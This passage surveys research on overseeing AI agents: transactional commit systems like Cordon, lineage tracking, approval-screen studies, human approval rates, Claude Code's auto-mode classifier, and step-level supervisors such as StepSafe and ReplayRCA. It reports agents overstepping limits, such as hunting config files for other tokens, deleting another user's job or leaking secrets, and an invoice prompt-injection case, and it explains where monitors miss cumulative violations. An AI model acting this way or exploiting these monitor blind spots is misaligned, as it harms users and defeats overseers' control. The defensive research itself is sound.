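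Another problem with adding the harms together is that a repair can trade one for another. With equal weights, an agent can clear two alerts and break two agreements without changing the score, though the customers covered by those agreements might object. An overseer could require that none of the three counts rises and, separately, that no record disappears. The agent would then have to undo some repairs that are good overall.

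*POLAR* objects that STRATUS builds its undo sequence from actions it has already taken, so an overseer can inspect the sequence only after the agent has acted.

Bindschaedler relies more on restricting what agents can do than on scoring the result. His agents choose from seven actions, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. Each action has a declared way to recover if it fails, and a small trusted program checks every plan before carrying it out. Irreversible actions need an operator's explicit permission. In simulation, this design reduced the rate of harm caused by agents from 77% to 4%. On a running test application, the rate was zero, compared with 90% for agents that could use any command.

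Limiting the agent to seven actions makes it less flexible. None of them creates a missing storage class, so an agent that needed to create one to repair the hotel application would have to wait until an operator had defined that action and its undo.

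## Checking a whole task before anything leaves: the Cordon system

If an agent repaired an online shop and then posted the shop's database password in a group chat, STRATUS's severity score wouldn't change. Cordon, a research prototype from 2026, looks for faults like this. It records where each piece of an agent's work came from, holds back the effects until the task is complete, and then checks the task as a whole.

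In Cordon's main example, an agent investigates an outage with four tool calls. It reads a service's logs, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Suppose the logs contain a secret key, and the agent copies it into the summary.

| Call | What a check on this call finds | What Cordon records |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | The agent has permission to read them | The logs, labelled as containing a secret |
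| Summarise them | Nothing leaves the agent's workspace | The summary, with a link to the logs |
| Write the note | The file is in a folder the agent may use | The note, with a link to the summary |
| Message colleagues | The agent often posts to this channel | The message, with links back to the logs |

Each call is ordinary by itself. The fault is that the key moves from the logs to the message over several calls, none of which contains the whole path.

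### What a checker can't see

A checker can only use what it observes. Let $h$ be everything that has happened in a task so far, $o(h)$ the part that the checker observes, and $\delta$ its decision to allow or block the next call. Then for any two histories,

$$o(h_1) = o(h_2) \implies \delta(o(h_1)) = \delta(o(h_2)).$$

Suppose the agent writes in a message that the payment service rejected the code "4f9c-71aa". The code is the number of a public bug report in $h_1$ and a live key from the logs in $h_2$. A checker that sees only the message and its recipients has to make the same decision in both cases. Allowing the message leaks the key in $h_2$, while blocking it keeps a harmless warning from colleagues in $h_1$. Making the checker more intelligent doesn't help unless it also sees more.

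Control engineers have a general version of this result, which *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) traces to Lin and Wonham. It concerns a supervisor that watches a machine and can disable some of its next events. The supervisor can enforce exactly the given rules only if they meet two conditions. First, the rules must never require it to stop an event it cannot disable. The second condition, called observability, applies when two permitted histories $s$ and $s'$ look the same to the supervisor. If the rules permit an event after $s$, and that event could also happen after $s'$, then the rules must permit it after $s'$ too.

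The two messages break the observability condition. A checker with this limited view can still prevent every leak by blocking both, but this also blocks permitted work. Waghmare and Sufi's gate is similarly conservative, because it prompts for review of outgoing calls after the agent has read data, whether or not the calls contain any of that data.

This argument concerns what a checker observes. A checker that examined calls one at a time could stop the message immediately if it could tell that the text came from the logs, so waiting until the end of the task needs another justification.

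One reason is that some harms build up over many calls. Suppose an overseer would refuse any cleanup that deletes more than 100 files. A checker that counts deletions can stop the agent at the 101st, but by then 100 files are gone. If Cordon holds the deletions back, it can reject the whole cleanup while every file still exists. Waiting also prevents the agent from telling colleagues about a repair that then fails, just as holding the confirmation email does in Atomix.

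### Approval that depends on history

In the records move, an overseer needed to know whether the agent had verified the copy, although verifying changed no record. The source of information can matter in the same way. Suppose an agent truthfully tells an investor that a company's sales fell by 12%. An overseer may accept this if the agent took the figure from a published report, but not if it came from confidential accounts, even though the statement is the same in both cases.

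The blogger mskala's essay *What Colour are your bits?* (2004) has an odder example. A friend said he had performed John Cage's silent piece *4′33″* as an MP3 file. Asked whether he had just compressed a file of zeroes, he said no, because that wouldn't have been a performance under the composer's rules. The essay uses "colour" for a property of data that people care about but can't find by inspecting the data.

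Security engineers have long used rules of this kind. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (2015) gives two classic examples of rules that require a system to check its past authorisations. Under a "Chinese Wall" rule, a consultant who has read one bank's confidential files may not read a competitor's. Under separation of duty, the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) presents a formal language for writing such rules so that a computer can always decide whether a history complies.

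The solution is to count part of the history as part of the state. Let $x$ be the current files, records and messages, and let $G$ be their lineage, the record of which earlier data and actions each of them came from. Whether a state is approvable depends on both $x$ and $G$. The two reports of falling sales have the same $x$ but a different $G$. The earlier procedure for finding safe states still works on the pairs $(x, G)$, though there are many more pairs than values of $x$.

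Cordon builds $G$ while the agent works. It gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link when the agent summarises the result, puts it in a file or uses it in a message. Cordon doesn't rely on the model's account of what it used, which may be wrong.

Deciding which links to add is difficult because a language model that has read the logs might use them in anything it writes afterwards. If Cordon links every later message to the logs, it will hold up harmless messages, but if it adds links only where a call clearly reuses a result, it may miss something the model repeats from memory. A person or program must also have recognised that the logs contain a secret.

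Noninterference, the strictest rule against leaks, requires that changing the secret would change nothing outsiders can see. To test this, a checker has to compare runs with different secrets, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that software watching a single run generally can't enforce such a rule. Cordon's developers use lineage as evidence about the one run that happened, and don't claim to prove noninterference.

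### From the first call to the commit

Cordon intercepts tool calls after the agent has chosen the exact arguments but before anything happens. It handles a task as one transaction:

1. Cordon prepares the transaction. It assigns the task an identifier, which every call with side effects must carry, and it refuses tools that can't describe what they change or records their use as a violation.
2. The agent works. Cordon makes local changes in a shadow copy, a private version of the files that only this task can see. If the agent edits a file and reads it again, it sees its edit, but nobody else does. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox, where Cordon stores each one with its recipient and lineage.
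3. Cordon validates the whole transaction. It checks the path from the logs to the Slack message, for instance, and counts all the files the agent wants to delete.
4. Cordon commits or aborts. On a commit, it copies the local changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. On an abort, it discards both. If a message needs approval, it stays in the outbox until someone decides.

Before committing, Cordon records every change it is about to make. If the software crashes while making them, Cordon compares this record with the files and either completes the local changes or reverses them. If it crashes while the agent is still running a command, a person has to review what happened, because Cordon can't determine how far the command got.

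Like Atomix, Cordon can't make messages to several outside services take effect together. It won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. In Zhu and colleagues' invoice example, this would avoid a second bill, but someone might have to find out whether the customer received the first.

### The nine conditions

Cordon may commit a transaction $T$ only if nine invariants hold:

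$$\text{commit}(T) \implies I_1(T) \wedge I_2(T) \wedge \cdots \wedge I_9(T).$$

They fall into three groups:

| Group | Invariant | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Secret-derived flow | No path leads from a secret to a recipient who may not have it |
| Flow | Lineage preservation | Lineage follows data through summaries and other changes that keep its meaning |
| Commit | Untrusted input | Untrusted text can't justify a change to sensitive files unless the transaction passes validation |
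| Commit | No early release | External effects stay in the outbox until the commit |
| Commit | Rollback correctness | A failed transaction leaves no local changes behind |
| Commit | Boundary completeness | The transaction includes every operation that has side effects |
| Authority | Least privilege | The agent's permissions cover only what this task needs, for a limited time |
| Authority | Scoped approval | Each approval covers one specific action |
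| Authority | Complete audit | Cordon keeps a lasting record of decisions, approvals, violations and repairs |

Rollback correctness requires every local file and setting that Cordon manages to return to its earlier state when a transaction fails, whether Cordon aborts it, an overseer refuses it, or it runs out of time. Rollback correctness doesn't cover messages that Cordon has already released.

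Boundary completeness matters most, because the other invariants apply only to operations that Cordon knows about. It is also weaker than its name suggests, because an operation may either appear in the transaction before the commit or be recorded by Cordon as a boundary violation. Recording a violation helps with the investigation but doesn't prevent the harm.

Scoped approval ties a person's permission to one object, one action, one recipient and one time period. If an overseer allows the agent to post a particular summary to the engineering channel within ten minutes, the agent can't use that permission to post a different summary, send this one to a customer, or post it the next day.

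Agent products have often got this wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security notices about faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script.

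A time limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because an overseer may withdraw permission before it expires. Santos-Grueiro tested this with Atomix. In ten runs with ordinary checks on the data, Atomix released all ten publications, though six lacked valid approval. When the service also checked for approval at the moment of writing, it accepted the four publications with valid approval and refused the other six. In two of those six cases, the approval had passed an earlier check.

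Cordon checks authority during validation, but an overseer could still withdraw approval after that check and before Slack delivers the message. To close this gap, Slack itself would have to check the approval as part of accepting the message. As with two-phase commit, this requires the outside company to cooperate.

### The 45 risky workflows

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows in areas such as programming, office work and customer support. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk: changing a sensitive file directly, changing one through a command, sending out a secret from earlier in the session, using a command to leak material derived from a secret, and deleting many files. For comparison, they wrote adapters that imitate existing defences, such as prompt checks, rules for each tool, restricted environments, output filters and monitors. All the agents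 used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Missed | Noticed only after commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 26 | 5 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

One workflow shows why the adapters missed so many. An agent investigating a fault at an online checkout reads a setup note and runs a helper command that the note recommends. The command also adds a line to a settings file for remote logins. A check on the request finds only a routine command, but Cordon runs the command on the shadow copy, finds the changed file and blocks the commit. Cordon needs little lineage information to catch this problem, so the total of 45 doesn't measure how much lineage adds.

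The score is also less impressive than it looks, because Cordon's developers built both the workflows and the adapters. The invariants that Cordon enforces defined what counted as a violation, so a harm the developers hadn't thought of couldn't count against it. The adapters only imitate other products, and each kind of defence was tested on just five workflows. A company that used several of these defences together might have stopped more than 14.

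Cordon's developers ran parts of two standard benchmarks to test whether it interferes with ordinary work. On τ-bench, agents completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the developers attribute to chance. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, agents completed every task with and without Cordon. A harder test would use harmless tasks that closely resemble the risky ones, such as sending a message that discusses the logs but leaves out the key.

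### Rollback and cost

The developers then tested rollback on five prepared sequences in which an agent makes a bad change, Cordon or git reverses it, and the work resumes. They ran 15 trials with each method.

| Method | Median time to reverse the change | Median number of differences left | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
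| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed them, but it couldn't repair one sequence in which the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon reversed changes fastest because it had done most of the work in advance, but over the whole sequence, including the failed step and the check that work could resume, it took 179 ms, while the git methods took between 100 and 111 ms.

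On the 45 risky workflows, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request, which is 22.7% longer. When the approver rejected the risky requests, they took 23.6 seconds, 7.5% less than without Cordon, because the agent stopped earlier.

These times include the wait for approval. When every request was approved, tasks averaged one request each, so the answers must have come within seconds. A person who read each request would take much longer. An approver who accepts everything would presumably also let the harmful effects through, because in such cases Cordon holds an effect only until someone decides.

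### Agentic transactions

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a broader set of guarantees. An agentic transaction is a sequence of steps $\langle r_1, \ldots, r_n \rangle$, where each step $r_i = (c_i, a_i, f_i)$ contains what the model has in view, the action it takes, and the feedback it receives. The system commits the sequence only if it satisfies the task's conditions and preserves every invariant. Otherwise, the system reverses the sequence's effects or compensates for them.

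Sun and colleagues adapt the four standard guarantees of database transactions:

- Semantic atomicity means that effects become visible only if every required step and check succeeds.
- Semantic consistency means that the result must fit the task and the evidence, even if the agent works differently each time.
- Semantic isolation means that agents working at the same time don't mislead each other, for instance through shared notes or unfinished drafts.
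- Semantic durability means that results, and the evidence for them, outlast the model's temporary memory.

Atomicity and durability resemble Cordon's rules on rollback, early release and audit. None of Cordon's nine invariants covers isolation between tasks, though its software locks files while it commits changes to them. The biggest difference is in consistency, where Cordon checks whether the agent was entitled to produce a result, while Sun and colleagues mainly ask whether the result is right.

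They built a data-analysis agent that checks its own work partly by measuring a model's confidence. For an output of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, written in context $c$, the confidence is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

The system calculates the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the tokens in a piece of code, with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, so the agent tries again.

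On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using the same Qwen model. With the newer GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's files and memory seems to have helped. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when this protection was removed.

These tests measure accuracy rather than safety. A confidence check could even favour a message that leaks the key, because a message that quotes the logs exactly is well supported by the evidence. The system also commits each round of exploring, acting and checking separately, whereas Cordon waits for the whole task. If the agent read a key in one round and sent it in another, each round might look fine on its own.

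### Effects that neither can hold back or see

Neither system can guarantee the safety of a tool whose workings it can't observe. Cordon's developers say its guarantees don't cover unsupported plugins, services that change without notice, or side effects it can't detect. Sun and colleagues promise to reverse only what is recoverable.

Even a familiar tool can have hidden effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, with its overseer's approval, marks an invoice as paid. A trigger (a rule the database runs automatically) also creates a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success, so a record of the agent's request would show nothing wrong.

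Their system, EffectMatch, compares the changes an overseer approved with the changes that occurred. It labels the result exact if they match, diverged if they differ, and indeterminate if it can't confirm that it has detected every change. On 12 business tasks, the researchers introduced faults such as missing updates and altered amounts. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 correct ones. A simpler method, which discarded the work only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 incorrect results.

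EffectMatch can do this before the commit only if the service lets it hold the changes open for inspection. With other services, it may detect a problem afterwards and stop the steps that depend on the faulty effect, but it can't undo the effect. Someone also has to write down the approved changes in advance.

If an agent's model runs on another company's computers, the key in the logs goes to that company as soon as the agent reads them, before Cordon checks the Slack message. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another system for running agents, lists language model calls, remote calls and exchanges with people among the external actions that the system can't include in its database transactions.

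Some tasks can't be done with a single commit at the end. Suppose an agent has to ask a supplier for a delivery date and then book a warehouse for that day. The supplier can't answer while the question is in the outbox, so the task needs at least two transactions, and between them the supplier already knows that the company plans to order. The overseer has to approve the question before anyone knows the answer or what the agent will do with it. Cordon's lineage also has to survive the first commit, or the agent could read a secret in one transaction and send it in the next.

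## What a person sees when asked to approve: the invoice study

When Cordon holds a message for approval, someone has to decide whether to release it. Cordon's tests used an approver who accepted every request or one who rejected the risky ones, so the tests don't show how well a real person would decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people on such decisions.

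In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

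Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The leaked key in Cordon's Slack message was a cumulative violation too. A reviewer who sees a list of all the steps still has to work out which ones matter.

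### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does some of this work for the reviewer. Behind it is a monitor that, like Cordon, records the agent's calls and their lineage without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the file inherits the lineage of all of them:

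$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

So report.csv keeps its link to the raw rows whatever the agent calls it. The rule is conservative, since a file inherits an input's lineage even if the agent used nothing from that input. Lineage alone can't settle the invoice case, because a proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

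Before an action with consequences, the monitor compares its combined effect with the user's restrictions and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the lineage needed to judge the action is incomplete.
- **Violation:** the lineage is complete, and the action would break a restriction.
- **Allowed:** the lineage is complete, and the action would break no restriction.

The monitor tests for completeness first, so it never treats missing evidence as permission.

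The reviewer doesn't see the verdict. The screen instead follows four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The screen shows the real tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor.
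4. Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and any gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing.

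| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and every earlier event as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

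Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the ledger organised the same facts.

The second drop may be due to chance. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate the difference between the last two screens at −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. That interval includes zero and is wide because only 20 people used each screen. They also didn't preregister the study, that is, publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger, since the interval for the time saved, about 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero.

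The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which is where it should have helped most. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each screen. A single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the derivation step by step.

Every statement in the study was correct. A real monitor will sometimes be wrong, and a confident false statement could persuade people to approve something they would otherwise have questioned. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include false statements to test whether reviewers catch them.

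Half the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most people would meet at work. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people with the ledger behave as they did in the study. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 1,400 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 19 in 20 refusals would be mistakes. People who keep finding nothing wrong would probably become less suspicious and so miss more of the unsafe requests.

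### The monitor without a reviewer

Hossain and colleagues then tested the monitor by itself on 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points with nothing wrong, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, so cumulative violations were harder for the monitor as well.

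They also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, carried out unsafe effects in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%) without the gate and in six (5.0%) with it. The gate also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent finished, from 104 of 120 to 100. A second small model gave similar results.

Removing parts of the monitor shows which ones matter for cumulative violations:

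| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | Unsafe effects carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 6 of 120 |
| No links between files and their sources | 60.0% | 18 of 120 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's restrictions | 37.5% | 27 of 120 |
| Complete, but with some events unrecorded | 63.8% | 8 of 120 |

The fourth row is evidence against relying on general warnings about sensitive actions. Without the user's own restriction, the monitor missed most cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

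The last row is probably closest to ordinary use, because many tools don't report everything they do. Few unsafe effects got through, but only because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't classify. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.3% with complete records to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unclassified cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, and letting the gate handle the rest. That would save legitimate work and give people fewer decisions to make.

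These results come from 24 attack templates, each run in several scripted variations, so the 120 violations amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. When the attacks adapted to the monitor, it detected 75.0% of the cumulative violations.

### How people approve requests at work

People who use agents every day approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the acceptance rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as 93%. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave it as 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. This difference suggests that users look harder at a whole plan than at a single command, though plans may just give them more to disagree with.

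A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

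Even with the least informative screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. The two studies used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, while the testers encountered a single dangerous command in the middle of other work. The testers' situation is much more like a real overseer's, although they weren't working on their own code and had less at stake.

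Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was still 61%. Reviewing the code won't reveal that an agent read a password file or deleted a database table along the way. Only 20% of the developers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

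Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that people review more carefully when the risk is greater.

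Developers who inspected diffs, which list an agent's changes line by line, were less likely to approve several dangerous kinds of action. Wu and colleagues point out that a diff, unlike many prompts, gives people something concrete to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever the script contains.

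### Replacing the person who clicks "approve"

Many Claude Code users had already stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as Wu and colleagues note, so some have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

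Anthropic responded by giving most of the decisions to another model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this as a preview on 24 March. It became the default for new sessions on the main subscription plans on 14 August, and a later version extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for its calls and keeps instructions planted in a document from reaching the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session,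 the agent has to ask the user.

Anthropic designed it to stop several kinds of behaviour recorded in an internal log. In one case, an agent got an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

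Hiding tool results from the classifier also hides some of the data's lineage. In the invoice case, the classifier's input would include the instruction to send totals only, and it might include a command that copies the rows. But if a tool returned a file that already contained the rows, the classifier could not detect that. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

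The classifier did far better than the testers, blocking 89% of the commands that 86.4% of the testers approved. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Its performance also didn't decline during a session. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked only 0.4%, so it wasn't catching dangerous commands simply by blocking everything.

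The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, letting 17% through. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic may have improved the classifier since then, but the problem is hard to remove because the classifier has to infer from a few words what the user would have permitted.

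All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents run longer. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as in changes to live systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

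### When to intervene: StepSafe

The classifier judges each call as it comes, but some calls are merely worrying. An automated reviewer that blocks the first suspicious step will stop a lot of good work, while one that waits for certainty may be too late. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, train a reviewer to choose the right moment. They mark three steps in each unsafe run:

- The signal $s$ is the first step at which the risk becomes visible.
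- The boundary $b$ is the first step that breaks the rules.
- The last preventable step $h$ is the one that makes the harm irreversible, unless the reviewer stops it.

They always satisfy $s \leq b \leq h$, and any of them can coincide. In the invoice case, the signal is copying raw rows into report.csv, and sending the file is both the boundary and the last preventable step. Suppose instead that an agent copies a confidential salary table into a shared folder, creates a public link to it against company rules, and emails the link to an outside firm. The three steps are different in this case, and a reviewer who misses the public link can still prevent the harm by stopping the email.

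At each step $t$, the reviewer may let the agent continue, ask the user a question or stop the action. During training, Gu and colleagues score each choice according to when it is made:

| Moment | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still some steps away | −1 | 0 | +1 |
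| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The training compares several responses to the same step of the same run. If response $i$ scores $\sigma_i$ and there are $G$ responses, its advantage is

$$A_i = \sigma_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma_k.$$

Suppose three responses between the signal and the boundary are "continue", "ask" and "stop", with scores of −1, 1 and 0.5. Their advantages are −1.75, 1.25 and 0.5, so training makes asking more likely and continuing less likely. A mistake later in the run doesn't affect these numbers, whereas a single score for the whole run would also penalise the correct decisions before the mistake.

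The reviewer also has to learn when not to flag the agent's actions. When it keeps raising the same kind of false alarm, it writes a rule explaining why the action was harmless. Gu and colleagues keep the rule for training only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations it is tested on.

They tested two sizes of StepSafe on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

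| Reviewer | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard, an earlier open reviewer | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent, another open reviewer | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent stops nearly every unsafe run, but it also interrupts about two thirds of the safe ones. Of the open reviewers tested, StepSafe best balances stopping unsafe runs with letting safe ones continue, although GPT-5.6 Sol beats both versions of StepSafe on both measures without special training. The larger StepSafe interrupts a quarter of the safe runs, which would be hard to tolerate if each interruption needed a person's attention.

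The smaller version first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step before it in 29.4%, and at least two steps before it in 19.5%. It intervened too late or never in 21.3%.

These timings depend on where GPT-5.6 Luna marked the three steps. Another model checked the marks. Gu and colleagues show that the marks fit the benchmarks' own labels, but those labels only classify whole runs as safe or unsafe. The runs were also recordings, so nobody knows what each agent would have done after an interruption.

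### Whether the intervention helps: ReplayRCA

To find that out, a researcher has to run the rest of the task. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent handles refunds, orders, emails and stock. The simulation is deterministic, so a researcher can restore it exactly to any earlier step.

A supervising model watches a recorded run and may intervene once. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, it sees the run so far and the next action. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another. The supervisor isn't told whether the run will fail, and it can't advise the agent.

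If the supervisor intervenes at step $t$ with action $a'$, Canale and Soulis restore the shop, carry out $a'$ and let the same agent finish the task, five times over. They do the same with the agent's original action $a_t$, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help. The score is

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{\text{successes after } a'}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after } a_t}{5}.$$

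They also asked models to review failed runs and choose one action to replace, and scored the replacements the same way. In one run, an agent refunded a customer for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, up from one out of five with its own email, for a score of +80 points. Another model instead changed the amount of the preceding refund, and the agent succeeded zero times out of five, down from three out of five with its original refund, for a score of −60.

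For live supervision, Canale and Soulis used 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. They subtracted five points for each intervention to account for the disruption.

| Supervisor | Average effect on failing runs | Interventions in the 25 good runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
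| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they often chose the wrong moment or the wrong replacement. Some failures probably needed more than one correction. Interventions in good runs did little damage, because the agent usually finished the task anyway.

GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when it reviewed the same 62 failures afterwards, scoring +45.2. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, but this result is a reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

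The simulation is small, and failures were much more common in it than they would be in a working business. Canale and Soulis also judge a run's success by the shop's final state. For stock, they check only the net change, so an agent can remove 500 items by mistake, add them back later and still succeed. In a real shop, customers would find those items out of stock in the meantime.

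## Stopping or redirecting an agent halfway

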